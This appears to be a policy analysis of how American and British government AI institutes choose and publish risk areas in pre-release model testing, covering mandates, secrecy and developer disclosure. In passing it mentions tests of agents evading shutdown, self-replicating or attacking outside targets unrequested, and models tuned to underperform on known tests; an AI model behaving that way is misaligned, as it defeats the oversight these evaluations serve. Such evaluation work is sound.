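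Press reports agree that the tests concern hacking. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as cybersecurity assessments that measure a model's offensive abilities before wider release. This description matches the order, but it relies on what officials said they had built. Nobody outside the process can check whether the final text also covers biology, autonomy or safeguards, or how capable at hacking a model must be to count as covered.

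CBS News reported in September that neither the US government nor a company has to release the results of a review or say whether one took place. When no US result is published for a new model, readers therefore can't tell whether the developer refused a review or the government tested the model and found something serious.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to release the framework (Rocco, *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework*). The advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) describes the signatories as coming from both the left and the right. In their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), the organisations object that giving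 the government priority access to very powerful technology through a confidential process raises questions of public accountability. They accept that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions of the framework.

Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these matters. He linked the secret framework to a wider lack of openness in the administration.

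Governments have good reasons for some secrecy. A developer that knew the exact test tasks could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a hacking test may use software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. A company may also be less willing to hand over a model early if it expects an embarrassing result in the news. These reasons justify withholding the tasks and individual results much more than the general rules. UK AISI has published how its simulated networks work, how many steps an attack takes and how many tokens a model may use, while keeping many of its tasks private. The American government could similarly publish the areas it tests and roughly where the threshold lies.

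### What developers disclose

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a "system card", a report on the model's abilities and risks that may describe tests by outsiders. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that system cards can give scant detail about how testers reached their results, and that there are no standards for what evaluators' reports include. A developer can name an institute and a hazard area without giving a score, or leave out the test.

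OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how the public record of a model is now pieced together from several parties.

| Tester | Area | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Unrequested actions | How often Astra attacked outside targets in a simulation |
| US government | Unstated, though the June order concerns hacking | Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the process "productive" |
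| SecureBio, a non-profit | Biology | The conditions of the test, including its length |
| OpenAI | Alignment, among others | Its own summary in the system card |

The American row has the least information, although the American review may have been the most thorough of the four. CBS News reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made his remark to Axios. The remark is good evidence that a review took place, because the government could easily contradict a false claim. It is very weak evidence about the result, because a company might call a review productive whether the testers found nothing or found a serious flaw that the company then fixed.

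The British row is fuller, but UK AISI's published figures cover only one kind of behaviour. The institute may also have tested Astra's biology or hacking abilities. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee by letter that it had tested the model before release, and the published account of the letter does not limit the testing to supply-chain attacks.

SecureBio's disclosure shows that results can also be missing because testers had too little time. OpenAI agreed to five business days of testing, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment but received only four. Under the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. The two government institutes also worked under time limits in 2024, and a tester with only a few days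 will drop whole areas before it drops the most important one.

Because the developer chooses what to report, readers should treat a mention of government testing differently from a description of its outcome. For example, if favourable and unfavourable government findings on a company's models were equally common, and the company mentioned 90% of the favourable ones and 30% of the unfavourable ones, a finding it mentioned would have a 75% chance of being favourable. Its public record would look better than its real one, even if every sentence in it were true. If it said nothing about a test that the reader knew had taken place, there would be an 87.5% chance that the result was unfavourable.

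These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows why the confidentiality of the American process matters. A company's silence is informative only if readers know that a test took place. If the government and the company can both keep a review secret, readers cannot distinguish a company withholding an unfavourable result from one that was never tested.

An institute's own publications offer some protection against selective reporting, because readers can see what a company has left out. UK AISI's result on Astra, for example, showed a weakness that the favourable average in OpenAI's system card had hidden.

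This check now depends on whether the British institute can get the models. According to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek summary of a Politico report, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the American government had tested them. Politico's sources were a person with knowledge of the matter and a senior American official, who said the government wanted to protect American systems before companies shared the models with allies.

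Anthropic seems to have complied for now. It did not give Claude Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI, and announced that the model was available only to a group of American organisations while it worked with the government to widen access. De Zoete acknowledged in his letter that the institute did not have the model, but wrote that it still tests some of the world's most capable models before release.

If UK AISI publishes nothing on Mythos 5.1, the most likely reason is that it couldn't test the model, so it would be wrong to infer that the institute found no problems. The request also gives first access to the American government, which has stopped publishing results, while the British government, which still publishes them, has to wait. A British report could still appear after the American tests, but it might come too late to inform the first companies that use the model. If the American government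 asks for the same delay with every new frontier model, as the senior official described the policy, pre-release results like those on Opus 4.5 and Astra will become rarer, even if UK AISI wants to publish as much as before.

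## Mandates and other explanations for the choice of areas

CAISI asked about the Chinese Communist Party because the White House had directed it to test Chinese models for party talking points. Most areas are harder to explain. The two institutes' official mandates include areas in which neither has ever published a result on a named model, so readers cannot work out an institute's full mission from its reports. The American reports also changed considerably between 2025 and 2026, while the American mandate stayed almost word for word the same.

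### The British instructions

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defined the institute's mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, which is broad enough to allow almost any test. It expected the first evaluations to cover four areas: dual-use abilities (such as help with hacking, biology, chemistry, persuasion and disinformation), effects on society (such as biased answers, discrimination and loss of trust in democracy), the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The department used "loss of control" to mean that people might be unable to restrain a system that can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when they try to intervene.

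Several of these items appear in later work almost exactly as the department described them. In the o1 evaluation of December 2024, UK AISI tested whether agents could get around a shutdown, and in spring 2025 it published RepliBench, its tests of self-replication. The department also wanted to track whether people could use AI to build more powerful AI, which is close to one of the institutes' reasons for testing software and AI development. The department ruled out declaring any system "safe" or taking responsibility for release decisions, and the two institutes repeated this position in the disclaimers of their joint reports.

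Effects on society have no such match. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, from February 2024, lists them as one of the government's three main risk areas, along with misuse and autonomous systems. But the institute's first published results, three months later, left them out, and neither joint report includes a test for bias. UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, from November 2024, gives hacking, resistance to human control, and the manipulation of populations as its examples of risks worth measuring.

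The government renamed the institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* presents the new name as a way to strengthen protection against national security threats and crime, and announces a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. The government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Ten days later Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, explained the focus in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, giving chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples.

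Kyle had also promised that the institute's work "won't change", according to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told reporters that the focus had been on security from the start, according to the news site DIGIT. The published test results mostly support both claims. The government had dropped bias, an area in which the institute had never published a result on a named model. Even the work on crime began before the announcement. UK AISI had already written its Criminal Activity requests, some of them about fraud, with advice from the Home Office and used them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

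A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope and risked failing to address a range of harms it had promised to tackle. Even if the institute had published nothing on bias by its second year, it might still have done so in its third, so the earlier reports don't show that he was wrong.

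Since the renaming, the institute has published on all of Kyle's themes, but mostly as general research. Its posts include one on how AI will enable future crimes (mid-2025), one on child sexual abuse material (December 2025) and one on a method for measuring how much models help with fraud and cybercrime (early 2026). None of these is about a named model. The institute also continued its research on society with a study of whether chatbots misinform voters in September 2025 and one on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, in April 2026. The area that has grown most in its reports on named models is unrequested actions, which was not among Kyle's examples but follows naturally from the loss-of-control section of the 2023 paper.

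The institute has also since moved out of the science department, where it began. The UK government's web page *AI Security Institute* describes it as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The page gives its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which again rules out very few risk areas.

### The American instructions

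The American institute's early documents stressed cooperation. As an AI summit opened in Seoul in May 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo published a strategic vision for the institute and announced plans for a global network of similar institutes, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. A year later, the Trump administration considered renaming it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, but eventually chose another name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work.

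The final statement from the US Department of Commerce, issued in June 2025, lists six duties. CAISI would lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would compare American AI with that of adversaries and track the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. It would also look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave). The other three duties cover voluntary standards, coordination with other agencies, and representing American interests abroad, which now meant guarding against foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome.

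Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the center as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In an opinion piece the day after the announcement, Carvao (2025) saw the emphasis moving from safety to secure innovation. He found Secretary Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because it promised both to uphold national security standards and to stop them from limiting innovators. The text partly supports both views, since the three example hazards are familiar from 2024 but the duties on foreign systems have no counterpart in the joint reports.

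In July, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that CAISI study frontier models from China for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship and, "as appropriate", publish the results. The plan also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. Federal agencies were to contract only with developers whose models are free of "top-down ideological bias".

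The AI Action Plan suggests that national security tests in general cover biosecurity, deepfakes, weaknesses in critical infrastructure, foreign influence and the adoption of foreign systems, according to *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

CAISI published its DeepSeek report about two months later. NIST announced it as a response to the plan and repeated the two duties on foreign systems almost word for word. The table compares the main instructions to both institutes with the results they have published on named models.

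| Instruction | Date | Published results on named models |
|---|---|---|
| UK: hacking | Nov 2023 | From Nov 2024 |
| UK: biology and chemistry | Nov 2023 | None |
| UK: effects on society, including bias | Nov 2023 (bias dropped Feb 2025) | None |
| UK: safeguards | Nov 2023 | Nov 2024; briefly in July 2026 |
| UK: loss of control | Nov 2023 | Related skills from Nov 2024; unrequested actions from Nov 2025 |
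| UK: fraud | Feb 2025 | Some requests in Nov 2024, before the instruction |
| US: hacking | June 2025 | Nov and Dec 2024; from Sept 2025 |
| US: biosecurity | June 2025 | Capability in 2024, before the instruction; refusals only in July 2026 |
| US: chemical weapons | June 2025 | Only as part of the 2024 jailbreak test |
| US: adoption of foreign models | June 2025 | Sept and Dec 2025, then none |
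| US: security weaknesses in adversaries' models | June 2025 | Hijacking in Sept 2025 and July 2026 |
| US: backdoors | June 2025 | None |
| US: party talking points | July 2025 | Sept and Dec 2025, then none |

The instructions about foreign systems match the published evaluations most closely, because results on adoption, hijacking and talking points all followed within four months. The match is much weaker for biology and chemistry. Both governments named these areas, but neither has published a capability score in them for a named model since 2024.

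### Changing reports under an unchanged mandate

The renaming in autumn 2026 did not change the American body's duties. NIST's page on the body still lists the six duties of June 2025 and the same three example hazards, with "SI" substituted for "AI". Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis of Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, explains that "Super Intelligence" has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing law until Congress decides otherwise. The order also started a 60-day process for drafting a new legal definition, so the scope of some laws could eventually change.

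CAISI's duties therefore stayed the same for well over a year, but the contents of its reports changed. The reports stopped including political results and adoption figures after December 2025. They also dropped hijacking and jailbreak tests after September 2025, then included them again in July 2026. An unchanged list of duties can't explain these changes, though it may explain why CAISI considered those areas in the first place.

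The people who choose the areas may have changed. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around April 2026.

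Also in April, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its report on the model was its first on a Chinese model to omit political results. A cyber official's involvement could explain the narrower focus on technical ability, but the timing is the only evidence for this. CAISI may have settled the report's contents before either man had any say, and the July report on GLM-5.2 was fairly broad.

### The model under test

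The American mandate and the nationality of the models in American reports changed at almost the same time. Every named model that the United States has reported on since June 2025 is Chinese, so the political questions could be due to either the new mandate or the models. Questions about party propaganda make more sense for a model built under Chinese content rules than for Claude. Access also differs, since anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model, while an unreleased American model comes from a company that has chosen to share it, usually with a deadline and an interest in confidentiality.

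GLM-5.2 helps to separate the evaluator from the model, because both institutes published results on it in July 2026.

| Area | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Exploit-building and capture-the-flag tasks | Capture-the-flag tasks and simulated networks |
| Software, science and mathematics | Covered | Absent |
| Agent hijacking | Covered | Absent |
| Refusals in cyber and biology | Covered | Absent |
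| Political answers, cost and adoption | Absent | Absent |

Neither institute needed Z.ai's permission or had to wait for the model, so access can't explain why they covered different areas. A shortage of tests probably doesn't explain the gaps in UK AISI's coverage either, because CAISI ran one of its science benchmarks with an implementation for Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software, and UK AISI had its own jailbreak questions from 2024.

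The difference must then lie with the evaluators, but evaluators differ in more than their mandates. CAISI's stated aims were to assess GLM-5.2's capabilities, security and safeguards and to compare it with earlier American and Chinese models. UK AISI set out to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking, and GLM-5.2 was one of the models it used. Two teams with the same mandate would also have covered different areas if they had started with these different aims.

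The mandates may have influenced the questions each institute asked. CAISI's duties include tracking international competition, which gives it a reason to compare Chinese and American models in mathematics, and the British institute has no such duty. But CAISI's mandate also covers adoption and foreign influence, and it left both out. The GLM-5.2 comparison is therefore good evidence that the institutes differ, but weaker evidence that their mandates are the cause.

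Access matters more for closed models. When the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI, any resulting gap in the British reports would have reflected the companies' decisions, whatever the institute's mandate. The interruption may have been short, since Zvi's newsletter *AI #190* (October 2026) lists "UK AISI regains access" among its regulation topics.

### The available tests

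Evaluators may also choose areas because tests for them already exist. In 2024, US AISI used public benchmarks for all four of its areas, and UK AISI used some public material. Hacking tests are particularly convenient because a program can score them, whereas a laboratory trial in biology takes months. This would explain why hacking appears in nine of the eleven publications, even if mandates played no part.

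The available tests probably did not determine the choice of areas in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet report. US AISI and UK AISI tested the same four areas, although UK AISI withheld its biology results. In the three areas where both published results, they used mostly different tests, and their material overlapped much only in safeguards. US AISI used public sets such as Cybench and MLAgentBench, while UK AISI relied largely on private hacking challenges and its own collection of engineering tasks. If the tests had determined the areas, two teams with such different collections would probably have ended up with different areas. More likely, they had the same areas in mind and each used the tests it had. They were working together, though, so their agreement is not independent evidence that these areas matter most.

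The institutes' partners had a clearer influence on the questions than on the area names. Only UK AISI's safeguard test included the requests about ordinary crime that the Home Office had helped to write. The area names do not show this difference, but it is probably the clearest sign of a national priority in the report.

Evaluators can also write a test or have one made. CAISI wrote HijackEval and PortBench itself. For chemistry, it worked with Scale AI, whose head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could build more tests like DualChem "across any domains that they care about". Scale has a commercial reason to say this because it sells such work, but the government's choice of chemistry fits the mandate's mention of chemical weapons. The priority may be older than the mandate, as the government and Scale announced their partnership in February 2025, four months before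 the Commerce statement.

The availability of tests is least useful for explaining why areas disappear. By December 2025, CAISI had a set of political questions in four languages and a method for scoring the answers. Running the questions on DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 would have taken far less work than writing them, so the missing results must have another cause.

### The developers' own lists of risks

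AI companies' own risk policies name many of the same hazards. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first ones in late 2023. Both covered weapons and models that act autonomously, and OpenAI's also had a category for hacking. The hazards named were still similar in September 2026, when Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on the same day as the renaming order. According to Arnold & Porter, the companies agreed to monitor their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The Commerce statement of June 2025 gave the same three examples in the same order.

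An institute that relies on companies for access has good reason to test for the risks that companies already monitor. A developer with a policy on biological weapons knows how to respond to a worrying biology score, but it may have no obvious person to handle a finding outside its policy. The people involved also overlap. UK AISI says it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford by February 2024, and it took many of its autonomy tasks from METR, which also tests models for companies.

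It is unclear whether governments influenced companies' choice of areas or companies influenced governments'. The British policy paper came out after Anthropic's policy and before OpenAI's, so the dates don't suggest simple copying in either direction. Both may have drawn on the same research, or each may have concluded separately that weapons and hacking are the most serious kinds of misuse.

The developers' lists explain the core of the 2024 reports well. They do not explain the later American additions, because no developer's safety policy would lead an evaluator to measure how often a competitor's model is downloaded or how it answers questions about Taiwan. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 on hacking, agent hijacking and safeguards, although it reports that the developer, Z.ai, had published no benchmark results in those areas. CAISI's list of areas therefore came from somewhere other than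 Z.ai, whether from its mandate or from habits formed while testing American models.

### What the institutes are able to publish

The first three explanations concern what an institute tests, while secrecy affects what the public sees of the results. An institute focused on national security could therefore appear from its publications to neglect it. In 2023 the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that only governments can run tests related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. It promised to share findings where it could do so safely. On this reasoning, the government is least able to publish in the areas that most need a government evaluator.

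The American statement limits CAISI's own evaluations to unclassified ones, which should be easier to publish. But the agreements of May 2026 allow classified testing, and evaluators from across government may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies, according to NIST. A result produced with intelligence officials may be difficult to release even if CAISI led the work.

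How strongly a missing result suggests that no test was run therefore depends on how often the institute publishes in that area. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that an institute tested a model in both biology and hacking, and that the institute publishes 10% of its biology results and 90% of its hacking results. If no biology result appears, the chance that it ran the test falls only to about 78%. If no hacking result appears, the chance falls to about 29%. The percentages are made up, but the difference in publication rates is real, so the missing biology scores are almost no evidence that either institute has stopped caring about biology.

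The Kimi K3 assessment, published jointly by UK AISI and CAISI, deals almost entirely with hacking, although the institutes' combined mandates would have allowed a much longer report. A joint publication can include only what both institutes are willing to release, and hacking is the only area in which both have regularly published results on named models.

The institutes say the way Moonshot hosted the model limited their testing. That accounts for the small number of hacking tests, and it may also explain why the assessment covered no other areas, since nobody outside the company could yet download the weights. It can't explain why the assessment still covered only hacking when NIST updated the page on 12 August, after the planned release of the weights. Neither institute seems to have published a broader report on Kimi K3 since.

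An area may also be missing because it is another body's job. NIST runs a separate consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, which it renamed and reorganised in May 2026. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, its six task groups include one on bias and the limitations of generative tools and one on chemical and biological security. CAISI's reports on named models contain little or nothing on either subject. The consortium has published no records of its meetings or accomplishments, so it may not fill these gaps, but NIST has clearly not abandoned the subjects. Similarly, the 2023 British paper said the institute should avoid duplicating other organisations' work and named several that already studied AI's effects on society.

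### The international network's joint tests

The network of institutes that Raimondo proposed in 2024 has chosen quite different areas for its joint tests. In November 2024, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to hallucinate, which here meant making claims that the text it was given did not support. In 2025, the network tested how well models' safeguards work in different languages, with Singapore and Japan playing prominent roles, and then tested agents. The agent test covered the leakage of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to a July 2025 post by UK AISI.

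The choice of areas in these tests seems to follow from the missions of the institutions behind them. Singapore's institute is based at a university research centre that the country's digital regulator supports, and Japan's is part of an information-technology agency under the economy ministry. Such bodies want businesses and the public to be able to rely on AI services. A bank's assistant that leaks a customer's data, or a public information service that works well in English and badly in Malay, is a more immediate problem for them than a model that helps someone develop a pathogen. Testing in local languages also matters more in countries where developers have tested their products less.

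Two of the rival explanations account for the choice almost as well. Governments with different alliances and levels of security clearance can't easily share tests on weapons, but they can share questions about hallucination with anyone. The exercises also had a different purpose, which was mainly to improve testing methods. UK AISI describes the agent exercise as a way of advancing methodologies, and the network now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A harmless subject is a sensible choice for checking whether testers in different countries get the same result, even if everyone involved thinks biological weapons are the greater danger.

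The British institute's work in the network is the most useful evidence here. In July 2025 it took part in a test of data leakage, and that November it published its own report on misaligned behaviour in three Anthropic models. Its mandate was the same both times, but who it was working with and the purpose of the exercise had changed. Fraud is the exception, because the institute's renaming five months before the July test had made it a British priority, so both the mandate and the partners favoured studying it.

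### The case for and against inferring a mission

An area is good evidence of an institute's mission if the other explanations would not have predicted it. Political answers meet this standard better than any other area. CAISI had no ready-made test, and developers' safety policies gave it no reason to write one. The models' Chinese origin made the questions possible but was not enough to make an evaluator ask them, since the British institute examined some of the same models and published nothing on the subject. The White House had asked for this kind of evaluation in its Action Plan about two months before the first results, and NIST presented the results as a response to that request. CAISI called its measure a "CCP alignment score", which is close to the plan's wording. Cost and adoption are nearly as strong evidence.

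Hacking is the area that the institutes cover most, but it's poor evidence by the same standard, because a published hacking score doesn't show which of several factors was decisive. Both mandates name hacking, good tests for it exist, developers track it, and governments are willing to publish at least some of the results.

Commentators who infer a mission usually start from official announcements rather than the reports. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) cited the British institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. The British institute's later work on hacking fits this reading. Its tests of whether agents attack outside targets without instructions fit less well, because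 they concern what AI systems might do on their own rather than how a hostile state might use them.

The strongest argument against inferring that the mandates caused the choice of areas is that a mandate may describe work an institute is already doing. The British announcement of February 2025 gave crime new prominence, but UK AISI had tested Sonnet with requests about crime three months earlier. The American statement of June 2025 named cybersecurity and biosecurity, both of which US AISI had tested the previous year. Hogarth made essentially the same claim when he said that the focus had always been on security. If he is right, the name and the mandate followed from the work. This argument doesn't apply to the political questions, since neither institute had published anything like them before the Action Plan.

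In a letter of August 2026, Representative Khanna takes the missing political results as a sign that the center can't fulfil its mission without stable leadership. He connects the gap to the removal of Collin Burns in April and the resignation of his successor, Chris Fall, in July. On this view, missing areas are evidence of the center's condition and only weak evidence of its mandate.

The letter's claim that CAISI stopped publishing something it had been asked to study is correct, but its explanation of the cause is less convincing. CAISI published the first report without political results on 1 May, between the two departures, when it had a director. The GLM-5.2 report, in July, was the broadest since the one on DeepSeek, and CAISI was finishing it at about the time Fall resigned. Under the Action Plan, CAISI was also to publish "as appropriate", so it could leave out the results without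 disobeying. It might have judged them unimportant, too sensitive or not worth the staff time, and the wording of its mandate is consistent with any of these reasons.
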